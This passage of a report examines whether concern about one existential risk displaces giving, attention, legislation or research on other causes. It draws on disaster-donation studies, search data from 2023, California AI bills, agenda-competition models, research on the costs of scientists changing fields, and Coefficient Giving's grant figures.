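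The test could also miss some losses, because it didn't cover gifts to charities in other states and churches don't have to file the returns it used. A national research charity, for example, could have lost money without appearing in the results. People responded mainly to tornadoes in their own state, and distance mattered less than the state border. Deryugina and Marx suggest that local media coverage or a feeling of kinship with people in one's own state may explain this.

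### Appeals that change when people give

*Lift and Shift* (Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm, 2017) uses records from the Charities Aid Foundation, a British organisation that runs accounts people use to donate to charity. The records show the date and recipient of 4.5 million gifts, made by 107,559 donors to more than 80,000 charities between June 2009 and July 2014. In that period the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money jointly for 13 large aid charities, launched six national appeals for disasters abroad.

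| Weeks since the appeal began | Gifts to the disaster charities | Gifts to all other charities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | +381% | +10% |
| 6 to 10 | +54% | below normal |
| 11 to 15 | +12% | back to normal |
| 16 to 20 | back to normal | normal |
| Whole 20 weeks | +71% | no significant change |

After a disaster appeal, donors brought forward gifts to other charities that they would otherwise have made a month or two later. A researcher who stopped after five weeks would therefore have wrongly concluded that disaster appeals help every charity. Over the whole period, total giving was almost 7% higher than normal, while gifts to other charities fell by an estimated 0.8%. They would have fallen by 4.5% if the disaster charities had gained entirely at the expense of others, and a fall that large is inconsistent with the data. The estimated fall would imply a displacement rate of roughly 0.2,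 but it is too small to distinguish from zero.

Only donors who gave to disaster appeals increased their gifts to other charities in the first weeks, which suggests that the increase didn't come from those charities advertising more or from the appeal reminding everyone to give. Donors also weren't simply saving effort by making several donations in one sitting. Of those who gave to both kinds of charity within five weeks of an appeal, 42% did so on the same day, compared with 52% at other times.

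Scharf and colleagues explain the pattern with a model of "warm glow", the satisfaction people get from the act of giving. The warm glow from a gift of s pounds is

ω = α × s

where α is the amount of satisfaction each pound brings. An appeal raises α for the disaster charities, so a unit of warm glow now costs only 1/α pounds, which is less than before. People respond to the lower price by buying more of it, and pay for it by spending less on themselves. The published version, *Lift and Shift* (2022), concludes that the timing of the gifts makes sense only if warm glow from one charity can replace warm glow from another, and if warm glow now can replace warm glow later. So two charities may be substitutes in donors' minds without either losing money, because the appeal also increases the total.

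Donations to health charities did fall by about 5% over the 20 weeks. This may be a real loss that doesn't show up in the average, but Scharf and colleagues tested six categories of charity, so there was roughly a one in four chance of at least one false alarm.

The rise in total donations from the accounts may not mean that donors gave more overall. Donors can't take back money they have paid in, so all of it will eventually go to charity, and some of the extra giving may have used money that would have gone to other charities years later. If donors made up for a 7% rise over 20 weeks by giving less over the following two years, their donations would fall by only about 1.3%, which would be hard to notice. Donors could also have cut gifts made outside their accounts.

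### When charities and politicians compete

Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues (2024), in *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?*, found much more displacement. They compared donations to the American Red Cross and to political campaigns in the same American counties. In the six weeks after a major disaster abroad, Red Cross donations rose by 34.9% and political donations fell by 18.8%. At average levels of giving, political donations fell by 42 cents for each extra dollar given to the Red Cross.

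They then tested the opposite direction, using political advertisements. Campaigns buy television advertising by region, so neighbouring counties on either side of a regional boundary can see very different amounts of it. Where people saw more political advertisements, they gave more to politicians and less to the Red Cross, with a displacement rate of 0.33.

An earlier version of the study, by Petrova, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2020), checked other explanations. People didn't cut their retail spending after foreign disasters, so they weren't simply short of money. The Red Cross hadn't reduced its mailings in places with more political advertising either. But the estimates changed a lot between this version and the later one.

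| | 2020 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Change in Red Cross gifts after a foreign disaster | +27.2% | +34.9% |
| Change in political gifts after a foreign disaster | −3.75% | −18.8% |
| Fall in political gifts for each 1% rise in Red Cross gifts | 0.14% | 0.53% |
| Fall in Red Cross gifts for each 1% rise in political gifts | 0.08% | 0.59% |

Both versions found displacement in both directions, which is some evidence that it is real. But the estimates of its size grew fourfold or sevenfold between versions, so the final figures are weak evidence of how large it is.

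The dollar figures also depend on the Red Cross being the only charity in the data. Many other charities raise money after a disaster. If the Red Cross received a third of the additional gifts, the 42 cents that politicians lost would correspond to $3 of disaster relief instead of $1, and the rate would be 0.14. For political advertising, the rate may instead be too low, because other charities may have lost money too. The political records also include only donors whose contributions exceed $200, so someone who cuts a contribution from $210 to $190 may disappear from the records, which makes a $20 cut look like a $210 one.

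### Is there a fixed budget for doing good?

All three studies could be right, even though the tornado and appeal studies appear to contradict the political one. The tornado and appeal studies used tax deductions and Charities Aid Foundation accounts, which cover gifts to registered charities but not to political campaigns. If Americans paid for tornado relief partly by giving less to politicians, Deryugina and Marx would have recorded a rise in total giving and missed the fall in political donations.

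This matters for existential risk because some of the work is political. A donor who wants governments to regulate AI can fund research at a charity or donate to candidates who promise new laws. The political study suggests that an appeal for a pandemic charity could reduce donations to those candidates, even if it doesn't reduce donations for the research.

Gee and Meer reviewed the evidence in 2019, before either version of the political study had appeared, and found it mixed. They begin with the Ice Bucket Challenge of 2014, in which people filmed themselves being soaked to raise money for research into ALS, a fatal nerve disease. Donations to the ALS Association more than tripled, yet American giving stayed at around 2% of GDP from 2012 to 2017. That stability is weak evidence of a fixed budget for giving, because one charity is such a small part of the total that the percentage would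 hardly have moved even if none of the extra money had been diverted from other charities.

Most of the disaster studies that Gee and Meer review found that giving to other causes held steady or rose. But Gee and Meer also cite a study by David Reinstein that followed the same people over time. Generous people give more to everything, which can make it look as if giving to one cause encourages giving to another when it doesn't. After Reinstein adjusted for lasting differences in generosity, he found that when people gave more to one type of charity, they gave less to others.

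A disaster may differ from the ordinary changes that Reinstein observed because it gives people a reason to donate more in total, as Salmon expected to do after an earthquake in Honduras. If so, people's donation budgets are fairly fixed from day to day and expand in an emergency. That would fit most of the results, though no study has tested it directly.

Similarly, in a survey that Deryugina and Marx cite, nearly 80% of American households said that giving to disaster victims hadn't affected their other giving. But Deryugina and Marx note that people may not like to admit giving less to other causes.

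### From households to foundations

Money for work on existential risk comes largely from a few big donors, and none of these studies has data on how such donors behave. A household that sends $100 to flood victims can make up for it by eating out less that month. A foundation has no personal spending to cut, because its money is already set aside for good causes. If it plans to spend its whole endowment eventually, an extra grant for pandemic prevention must come out of some other grant, now or later. Its total giving may rise this year, but over its lifetime the displacement rate across all its causes is 1. A billionaire who hasn't yet decided how much to give away is more like the household, since they could respond to a new cause by giving more in total.

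The donors in the British study are the nearest match to a foundation. They had put money aside for charity in advance, as a foundation does, and just over half were among the most generous tenth of UK donors. But the median donor gave only £450 a year, and how 100,000 such people behave on average is a poor guide to what one foundation's board will do.

Existential risks also rarely produce an event like a tornado, with victims who can be filmed. The British data suggest that this may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because donations rose when the appeal began, not when the disaster struck. Scharf and colleagues also looked at the country's two big annual telethons, which are scheduled in advance and raise money for continuing problems such as child poverty. The telethons increased giving both to their own charities and to others, and giving did not fall afterwards. So fundraising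 can increase total donations without a sudden disaster, at least when it gets a night of national television and can show viewers the children in need.

Even a low displacement rate could hurt one risk area if the loss is concentrated there. At the 0.16 limit from the tornado working paper, a $1 million rise in gifts to pandemic prevention would cost other causes at most $160,000. If that loss were spread over all charities, and AI safety normally received one dollar in every thousand donated, AI safety would lose $160. If the new gifts came from people who support only those two causes, AI safety would lose the whole $160,000. The tornado study mostly describes donors whose giving is spread across many charities. People who give to reduce existential risk often know about several such risks and may well divide their giving among them.

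COVID-19 could in principle provide a more direct test. A researcher could check whether funders who increased their grants for pandemic prevention after 2020 cut their grants for AI safety or nuclear risk more than funders who did not. But there are so few large funders that the result might depend on one founder changing their mind or a fall in one company's share price. The tornado study, by contrast, could average over 327 disasters and nearly 27,000 ZIP Codes.

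## Records of search interest, lawmaking and research careers

Existential risk from AI suddenly became news in the spring of 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March. Within eleven weeks, the Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in AI development, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton had left Google to warn about the technology, and the Center for AI Safety had published its statement on extinction. If talk of extinction draws attention away from AI's present harms, interest in those harms should have suffered that year. Hardly anyone who joined the argument checked whether it had, but Erich Grunewald, the blogger whose data Swoboda and colleagues cite, did so in late 2023, using Google searches, Twitter followers, grants and new policies.

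### Searches, followers and grants in 2023

Grunewald works in AI governance and says he is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to their critics. He used Google search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk from AI affected interest in 14 other topics: four subjects, including copyright and algorithmic bias, five prominent critics, and five organisations. He measured interest in standard deviations, a unit based on how much each topic's search interest usually varies.

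When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for copyright fell by an estimated 0.3 and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software, rose by 0.3. These are fairly weak effects. A rise of 0.3 would take a topic from an average week to one busier than about 62% of weeks. For ten of the 14 topics, Grunewald could not distinguish the effect from zero. The other four were:

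| Search topic | Estimated effect of interest in existential risk | Change in interest after spring 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emily Bender, a linguist and critic of AI hype | +0.4 | −0.1 |
| Algorithmic Justice League | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| AI ethics | −0.1 | +1.0 |
| Copyright | −0.3 | +1.3 |

Both increases are for critics of the AI industry, and both decreases are for topics. Journalists writing about extinction often asked critics for a reply, so readers may have looked up the critics but not the harms they work on. Four results are too few to establish a pattern, but they are a reason not to treat the fame of AI ethicists as a measure of interest in AI ethics.

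The two columns can point in opposite directions because interest in AI as a whole was growing. Searches for copyright rose a lot after the spring, but according to the model, they would have risen more if extinction had stayed out of the news.

That conclusion depends on Grunewald's causal assumptions. He assumed that general interest in AI affects both interest in existential risk and interest in each of the other topics, and that whatever else affects one of these is unrelated to whatever else affects the others. The second assumption could easily be wrong. If a Senate hearing covers extinction and biased software on the same afternoon, searches for both will rise, and the model will wrongly treat one rise as an effect of the other. Searches for copyright might also drop every summer, when students stop writing essays. Extinction was in the news as summer began, so a seasonal drop could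 look like an effect of that news. Grunewald notes that copyright covers far more than AI, that his causal model is not accurate, and that its results are weak evidence.

He checked the method on five people known for warning about AI, who should have gained attention from interest in existential risk. The model estimated small gains for four of them. But the gain for Eliezer Yudkowsky was only 0.1, although he had just called in *Time* magazine for AI development to be shut down and was central to the news coverage. If the method barely detects an effect on him, an estimate near zero for a critic of facial recognition is weak evidence that she lost no attention.

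The other records mostly support Grunewald's view that little was lost. Critics who focus on present harms gained Twitter followers at least as fast during and after the spring as before it. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. Ford also raised its support for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which also works on present harms, from about $333,000 a year to $550,000. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over how long.

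However, foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so some of this money may reflect decisions made before the spring. Grunewald accepts this and claims only that the data make the worst and most immediate losses implausible. He also reports, as evidence against his own view, that three of the four round tables on risks at the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international processes and national governments were better placed to handle present harms. That is a sensible division of labour if those other processes have enough staff and political support.

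All of this describes the first few months. A newspaper might cover everything about AI while the subject is new, then assign its one technology reporter fewer topics. Grunewald's figures can't rule out that this has happened in the years since.

### Three years of AI bills in California

Grunewald's evidence on policy came mainly from the Biden administration's executive order. California now has a longer record, because Governor Gavin Newsom has decided on bills about both powerful AI models and present harms three years in a row.

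| Year | The most powerful models, and AI safety generally | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | vetoed a bill on catastrophic risks | signed several bills, including some on deepfakes |
| 2025 | signed SB 53, on safety plans and incident reports | vetoed SB 7, on firing and discipline by AI; signed a bill on children and chatbots |
| 2026 | signed SB 813 and AB 1405, on independent audits | signed SB 947, a narrower bill on firing and discipline |

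The record of a single year could support almost any conclusion. In 2024, present harms seemed to take priority. On 29 September the next year, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) announced SB 53, and two weeks later Newsom vetoed the bill to protect workers, which looks very much like displacement.

Newsom gave other reasons for the veto. According to Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, he objected that the bill required notices from businesses using "even the most innocuous tools", and said that forthcoming privacy regulations would cover part of the problem. His decision to sign a narrower bill in 2026 supports the view that these were his real reasons. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* explains that the 2026 bill left out hiring and promotion and dropped the requirement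 to notify workers before using a tool. From July 2027, employers in California may not rely on AI alone to fire or discipline anyone. The bill was one of 13 he signed on 30 September, and PYMNTS's *AI Can’t Fire You in California Without a Human* also describes new limits on AI in hospitals and on training AI with student records.

The audit laws of 2026 are harder to classify. SB 813 creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law requires AI companies to be audited, despite that headline, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The laws also aren't limited to the most powerful models, so an auditor could use the same framework to check whether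 hiring software complies with state law. But nine days after signing them, Newsom ordered officials to move some of the deadlines up by about a year and raised the possibility of placing verifiers inside the companies that build the most advanced systems.

State senator Jerry McNerney wrote SB 813 and both versions of the firing bill. In his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, he justified the audit law by citing "real threats to humanity". One legislator can therefore work on extinction risk and unfair dismissal in the same session. His staff still had to divide their hours between the two, and nobody outside the office knows whether more staff time would have made the firing bill stronger.

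The 2026 session therefore shows only that the legislature had room for both kinds of law. Without SB 53, the workers' bill might have passed a year earlier, or Newsom might have vetoed it in the same words. Researchers could test this better by examining bills that died because a committee ran out of time and checking whether bills on powerful models had taken up the hearings. They could also compare states that took up such bills with similar states that didn't.

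In the European Union, the record for 2026 looks worse for efforts to address present harms. The EU began enforcing its AI Act against general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, in August 2026, but legislators postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, to 2027 and 2028. A critic could say that Europe chose to police the technology that raises fears of extinction while giving employers more time to comply.

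But legislators could have postponed those duties because businesses lobbied for more time or because technical standards weren't ready, even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. The rules for general-purpose models also include duties on copyright, which address a present harm. And different officials do most of the enforcing, since the European Commission is responsible for general-purpose models and national authorities for most high-risk uses. Showing displacement would require evidence that legislators gave up the earlier deadline to keep the rules on models, or that staff moved from one job to the other.

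### Competition for a place on the public agenda

Political communication researchers have studied this kind of competition for decades, mostly with polls that ask people to name the most important problem facing the country. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, proposed that the public agenda is zero-sum, so one issue can rise only if another falls. An American evening news programme had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the *New York Times* usually had space for seven or eight. New channels were adding airtime, but Zhu thought they didn't increase the number of issues an audience could keep in mind. People name four or five important problems at most on average, even in surveys that let them list as many as they like.

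For two competing issues, Zhu's model of the change in public concern from one week to the next is

ΔP = b × M × Q − c × N × P

where P is the percentage of people most concerned about an issue, M is the amount of news about it, Q is the percentage most concerned about the competing issue, and N is the amount of news about that one. The constants b and c measure how easily news changes people's minds. The first product represents people whom the coverage wins over, and the second represents people whom the rival coverage takes away.

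Suppose that 10% of people are most concerned about the budget deficit and 20% about a war, and that the media run 10 stories on the deficit and 30 on the war. If b and c are both 0.01, each story converts 1% of the people most concerned about the other issue. The deficit gains 2 percentage points from the war and loses 3 to it, so concern about the deficit falls to 9%. Each deficit story converts more people than each war story because more people are worried about the war, so an issue that concerns few people can grow quickly from a small amount of coverage.

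Zhu tested the model on the deficit, the Gulf conflict and the recession, the three issues that worried Americans most between June 1990 and April 1991. News about the deficit drew attention away from the Gulf conflict, mainly around the government shutdown of October 1990. News about the Gulf conflict drew attention away from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as fighting approached. The two effects were about equally strong.

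Concern about the recession didn't follow the theory. News about the war or the deficit made people more concerned about the recession, probably because reporters speculated about the damage to the economy. News about one existential risk could likewise make people more concerned about another. For example, a report that an AI system had helped someone design a pathogen might make readers more worried about pandemics.

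Zhu still calls competition the norm because four of the six relationships between the issues fit the theory, but two of those four were not statistically significant, which weakens the support. The weekly figures also came from only 16 polls, with estimates filling the gaps between them. The three issues made up only 40% of the answers, and the model would have missed any movement to or from other problems. More fundamentally, asking people to name the most important problem forces issues to compete, just as the forced choice between messages about AI did.

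Zhu later tested the theory over a much longer period in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence* (Peng and Zhu, 2022), using Gallup's polls on the most important problem from 1958 to 2020. Peng and Zhu found that issues mostly competed, though some cooperated, and that the balance had not changed in six decades, despite the arrival of cable television and the internet. Issues about material security were more likely to compete with one another, while those reflecting postmaterialist values, such as self-expression and quality of life, were more likely to rise together.

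It isn't clear where existential risks fit in that scheme. Fear of nuclear war or a pandemic is about physical safety, which would predict competition, while concern for future generations is closer to the other group. Similar risks don't necessarily compete strongly, either. Zhu cites a study in which news coverage of AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases was either independent or mutually reinforcing. But after the Sewol ferry sank off South Korea in 2014, attention to the government's part in the disaster and attention to the ferry's owner displaced each other, both in the news and on social media. A health page can cover several illnesses, whereas the government and the owner were competing answers to who was to blame. Competing views of what is really dangerous about AI may displace each other in the same way.

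Like the research on COVID-19, these studies find that attention is often close to zero-sum. They don't show that concern is, since a problem can drop from first place to second without anyone worrying about it less.

### What researchers lose when they change fields

People also compete for a limited number of skilled jobs, and the records of this are much better because scientists publish their work. If a virologist starts publishing on machine learning, her papers show that she has changed fields, and her later ones give some idea of how well the move went.

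*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) measured how far researchers moved from their earlier work in 25.8 million scientific papers and 1.7 million US patents. For papers, it compared the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the same researcher's earlier papers. The distance between the two is one minus their cosine similarity, a standard measure of overlap. It is 0 if the new paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, and 1 if it cites none of them. If a biologist has always cited two journals equally, and her new paper replaces one of them with a computer science journal, the distance is 0.5. For patents, the study compared technology classes instead of journals.

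Physics World's *Thinking of switching research fields* reports that the further researchers moved from their earlier work, the less impact their new work had. Of the papers close to a researcher's earlier work, 7.4% were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, compared with 2.2% of the papers furthest from it. The new work was also less likely to be published. The penalty appeared in nearly every field and at every career stage, and it has grown over the past five decades.

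Scientists may change fields because their work is already going badly, so the researchers also compared each scientist's papers with one another. Papers close to a scientist's earlier work were then 2.1% more likely than usual to have a high impact, and papers far from it were 1.8% less likely. These are presumably percentage points, which would make the gap 3.9 points instead of 5.2. So most of the penalty remains when each scientist is compared only with themselves.

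COVID-19 provided another check because it gave researchers a reason to change topics that was unrelated to how their careers were going. Hill and colleagues compared about 83,000 papers on the disease from 2020 with 2.63 million on other subjects. The COVID-19 papers had more impact than average, but they too had less impact the further their authors had moved from their earlier work. A cardiologist who studied the virus's effects on the heart could expect to have more impact than an economist who modeled its spread.

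Anyone thinking of moving to a more important risk has to weigh these two effects against each other. At the extremes in the *Nature* study, a researcher is about 3.4 times as likely to produce a high-impact paper by staying in their field. If nothing else changed, a success in the new field would have to be worth about 3.4 times as much for the move to break even. It could easily be worth more than that to someone leaving an ordinary subject for a neglected existential risk. A move from pandemics to AI safety would require a large difference in value between the two fields, and estimates of that difference are very uncertain.

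Citations are only a rough guide to how useful the work is. A researcher who is little known in a field may get fewer citations for work of the same quality, and a report that persuades a ministry to regulate laboratories may get none. The figures also describe individual papers, so they don't show how quickly researchers recover if they stay in the new field.

Moving early doesn't fully avoid the problem. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes were less likely to get in the further the programme was from their previous field. A letter from someone in the new field seemed to reduce the estimated penalty from 0.035 to 0.009 per unit of distance, although with the study's main measure that difference could be due to chance. Dashun Wang, who led the *Nature* study with Benjamin Jones, told Physics World that institutions should pair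 newcomers with established scholars or give them protected time. A risk area that wants recruits from other fields may therefore need to pay for supervisors as well as salaries.

### The price of redirecting scientists

If changing fields is difficult, scientists should want compensation for doing it. The economist Kyle Myers estimated how much they want, using grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The NIH pays for most research through open competitions, but it also sets aside money for particular subjects. In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (LSE, 2019), a blog post about his study, Myers describes typical programmes of $2 million to $3 million on subjects such as opioid abuse or brain tumours in children. The decision to apply is easy for scientists who already work close to the subject, but those further away have to judge whether the money justifies the change and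 how many others will apply.

Myers used data on who applied to which programmes to estimate how much money it took to attract scientists whose work was a given distance from a programme's subject. In the abstract of his working paper, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), he estimated that moving a scientist by one standard deviation, which he called a qualitatively small change of direction, required a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. These figures imply an ordinary budget of about $333,000 a year, so a funder could support four scientists who already work on a subject for the cost of attracting one from slightly further away.

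The published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), still finds that switching is expensive, but its abstract omits these figures. The paper adds that the scientists who pursue targeted grants are more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. If so, part of the funder's benefit comes from drawing these scientists away from their previous work.

Funders may have to pay less to attract researchers to work on existential risk. Myers studied people responding to money, but some biologists would take a pay cut to work on a danger they thought could end humanity. They would still lack the same skills, so the loss of impact that Hill and colleagues measured could be just as large.

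A funder who wants to expand a risk area quickly can try to avoid both problems by hiring people who already do similar work. This works only while there are enough of them. After that, the funder must pay people to move from less related fields, and they will probably do less well, which is one reason returns to spending diminish.

### Research that COVID-19 pushed aside

In 2020 medical research shifted to COVID-19 faster than any funder could have arranged. *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature* reports that researchers from across the sciences published on the disease, and warns that many of them may have lacked the right background. That warning is consistent with the pivot penalty, but it does not show whether other research suffered.

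The COVID-19 pandemic clearly displaced some other research. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* cites a count of 1,200 clinical trials suspended by July 2020. It also cites work by Shan and colleagues, who found that as the top clinical journals published more articles on COVID-19, they published fewer on everything else. Leading journals have limited space, so the COVID-19 articles displaced others. But a cancer researcher whose article lost its place could publish it in another journal, so medicine may have lost less than those journals' readers did.

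*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* looked for signs of future losses. Because researchers often begin new projects by finding new collaborators, the study counted the pairs of authors publishing together for the first time in 9.5 million articles and preprints (papers released before peer review) from 2019 and 2020. The share of new pairs rose by about 40% on COVID-19 papers and fell by about 5% on other papers. If new partnerships lead to new ideas, other fields may have had fewer ideas to publish several years later.

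None of this shows how much of the loss came from competition. Lockdowns closed laboratories, cancelled conferences and kept patients away from hospitals, so trials of cancer drugs would have stopped even if nobody had studied the virus. To separate the causes, a researcher could compare immunologists, who could easily turn to COVID-19, with astronomers, who mostly couldn't. Both groups lived through lockdowns, so a larger fall in the immunologists' work on other topics would suggest that COVID-19 research had drawn them away.

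COVID-19 papers made up about 3% of the 2020 total in the data that Hill and colleagues used. Even if each had replaced a paper on another subject, other research across science as a whole would have shrunk by only about 3%. The loss could have been far larger in a small field whose members all know how to handle viruses.

### Why poor transfer cuts both ways

Risk areas that need different skills barely compete for staff. But people who do move between them lose much of their usefulness, so the area they leave loses more for each gain in the area that hires them.

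Suppose that each pandemic researcher does 10 units of good a year and that, for now, nobody can replace those who leave. The table compares what might happen if their skills transferred well or badly to AI safety.

| | Skills transfer well | Skills transfer badly |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers who move | 20 | 4 |
| Good each does in AI safety | 9 units | 3 units |
| Gain to AI safety | 180 units | 12 units |
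| Loss to pandemic prevention | 200 units | 40 units |
| Loss for each unit gained | 1.1 | 3.3 |

When skills transfer badly, pandemic prevention loses a fifth as much, but AI safety gains only a fifteenth as much. The displacement rate measured in people is exactly 1 in both columns, but the rate measured in good done is three times as high with poor transfer. Replacements would reduce the losses in both cases. If the laboratory could fill each post with someone who did 8 units of good, pandemic prevention would lose 8 units instead of 40 from the four departures in the right-hand column, less than AI safety gains.

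Where someone falls between the two columns depends on the work they move to as well as the field they leave. A virologist belongs on the right if she takes up the theory of machine learning, but nearer the left if she joins a team testing whether AI systems could help someone build a biological weapon, because that team needs to know about viruses. Most fields compete for managers and policy experts, who lose little of what they know when they move. It is usually better for specialists to follow their comparative advantage and stay, unless the new field is much more important or they are early enough in their careers to retrain.

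Software engineers can sometimes move to different work with hardly any retraining. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, reassigned about 150 of its product engineers while it was working to improve its safety and security. Its other teams gained exactly as many people as the product teams lost. The engineers kept the same employer and presumably many of the same tools, so the loss of skill was probably small. They had been working on commercial products, so the move took no one away from work on another existential risk. That could change if Anthropic hired from outside to fill the product jobs. Most of the new engineers would probably come from other technology companies, but a few might come from groups that write software for tracking outbreaks, which can't match the salaries.

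## How funders and career advisers divide their resources

Coefficient Giving, which changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, has funded work on AI safety since 2015. It also funds pandemic prevention, bed nets, scientific research and campaigns for farm animals. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. According to Alexander Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in 2025, including over $200 million from other donors. Its staff decide how to divide this money between AI and its other causes.

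### Dividing money between worldviews

Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* describes four worldviews, or sets of assumptions about what matters morally and how change happens. One favours measurable help for people alive today, especially the very poor, one aims to prevent global catastrophes, one backs scientific and technological progress, and one takes animals into account. The staff find all four plausible, so they divide the money among them, a practice they call worldview diversification.

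Coefficient Giving's main argument is that the worldviews have no common unit of value. People who think a hen's suffering matters even a little may rank farm campaigns far above global health, while those who think it doesn't matter at all will consider the campaigns worthless. More data about hens wouldn't settle this disagreement. Coefficient Giving accepts that many philosophers would reject its argument, and that some would insist on a common scale.

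It also argues from diminishing returns, which are a good reason to fund several causes whether or not they rest on different worldviews. But this argument is weak when the gap between causes is as large as the one Rethink Priorities' tool showed between biosecurity and GiveWell for one kind of donor. The case for funding several causes therefore depends mostly on the argument about units.

The other arguments are practical. A funder with staff in several fields can quickly expand its work in whichever one turns out to matter most, and what its staff learn in one field may help in another.

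Coefficient Giving's staff set the shares by judging how credible each worldview is overall, without using a formula. When it introduced worldview diversification in 2016, it said that diversifying need not mean dividing the money evenly. It thinks small donors can reasonably concentrate on one area, as Landsburg advised.

The drawback of this approach is that the last dollar does more good in some causes than in others, whichever worldview one uses to measure it. Coefficient Giving admits that it will "fail to maximize impact by any single standard". *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* suggests estimating the relative value of projects in different areas, then equalising marginal value across causes and years.

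Moving money between years can do more good for both causes even if their values have no common unit. Coefficient Giving therefore can't answer the point about years by replying that nobody can equalise such values. Suppose a funder gives $50 million a year to AI safety and $50 million a year to global health for two years. A dollar for AI safety does 3 units of good this year, before governments settle their rules, and 1 unit next year. A dollar for global health does 1 unit this year and 2 next year, when a new vaccine arrives. Over the two years, AI safety produces 200 million of its units and global health 150 million of its own. If AI safety gets all $100 million this year and global health gets all $100 million next year, the totals rise to 300 million and 200 million. Supporters of either cause should prefer this, without having to compare the two kinds of unit.

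The argument about units also gives no reason to protect funding for one existential risk from being moved to another. Work on AI, pandemics and nuclear war mostly falls under the same catastrophe-prevention worldview, so a funder can roughly compare how much good the last dollar does in each. If Berger's staff raised their estimate of the risk from AI, global health funding would have some protection because it belongs to a different worldview, but biosecurity funding would have much less.

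### Three years of grants

Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives the latest figures for its two largest programmes on catastrophic risk:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168 million | $351 million | on track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | over $150 million by September |
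| Biosecurity's share of the two | 15% | 16% | about 13% on these figures |

Biosecurity grants have grown fivefold in two years, but their share may still fall because AI grants are growing sixfold. The figures for 2026 aren't quite comparable, since the AI figure is a forecast for the full year. If AI grants total $1 billion for the year, biosecurity grants would need to reach about $185 million to keep their 2025 share.

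Spending on global health has also risen sharply. Coefficient Giving approved over $400 million in 2025 to help people and farm animals, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026). For 2026, it had promised $175 million to programmes that GiveWell recommends. GiveWell said this would be a little over 10% of Coefficient Giving's total for the year, which implies a planned total of less than $1.75 billion. In July, Coefficient Giving raised the promise to $1 billion, which together with the AI grants would come to at least $2 billion.

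Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that the organisation is increasing its allocation mainly because it expects Good Ventures and other donors to give much more in future. It would rather spend now, before more funders seek the same opportunities and saving a life becomes more expensive. It also halved its funding bar, the minimum good per dollar that a grant must achieve, so a grant can now qualify if it saves a year of healthy life for $100.

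Within global health, Coefficient Giving tries to equalise marginal value. It estimates that its new bar is about 4.5 in GiveWell's units, while GiveWell's was 6. A grant that barely meets GiveWell's bar would therefore do about a third more good per dollar than one that barely meets Coefficient Giving's. Coefficient Giving says that if the gap persists, it will consider raising its own bar or sending GiveWell more money. The announcement does not compare global health with AI safety in this way.

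Eric Dalva objected on the EA Forum that the GiveWell money would do more good over ten years in areas such as AI and biosecurity. Someone replied that Coefficient Giving had far more to give than before, so the $1 billion might not have reduced funding for those areas. This is a fair answer to the claim that one area lost money to another, but as with PEPFAR, new money still has an opportunity cost.

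That opportunity cost may be small here. Coefficient Giving says that staff time is the main limit on expanding its AI and biosecurity work, and that giving through GiveWell takes very little of it. The $1 billion therefore took little staff time away from AI grants. But Coefficient Giving could have saved the money for AI grants in later years, when it might have had more staff.

Concern about AI was a secondary reason to spend faster on global health. If advanced AI arrives soon and people handle it safely, the world could become rich enough to need less health aid, so money for bed nets would do more good now than later. Expecting advanced AI therefore raised spending on another cause in 2026, which is an example of crowding in. But Coefficient Giving calls the increase a one-off surge, and some of the money would otherwise have gone to global health in later years.

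### How a field can gain money and lose share

Suppose that three risk areas receive $50 million between them. The table shows two ways in which AI safety might then grow.

| | Before | New money arrives | The total stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | $20 million | $120 million | $30 million |
| Pandemic prevention | $20 million | $30 million | $15 million |
| Nuclear risk | $10 million | $10 million | $5 million |
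| Total | $50 million | $160 million | $50 million |
| Pandemic prevention's share | 40% | 19% | 30% |

When new money arrives, pandemic prevention gains $10 million, but its share of the total falls by more than half. When the total stays fixed, it loses $5 million but keeps a larger share than in the first case. Pandemic researchers have twice as much money in the first case, so comparing only shares would wrongly suggest that they were worse off.

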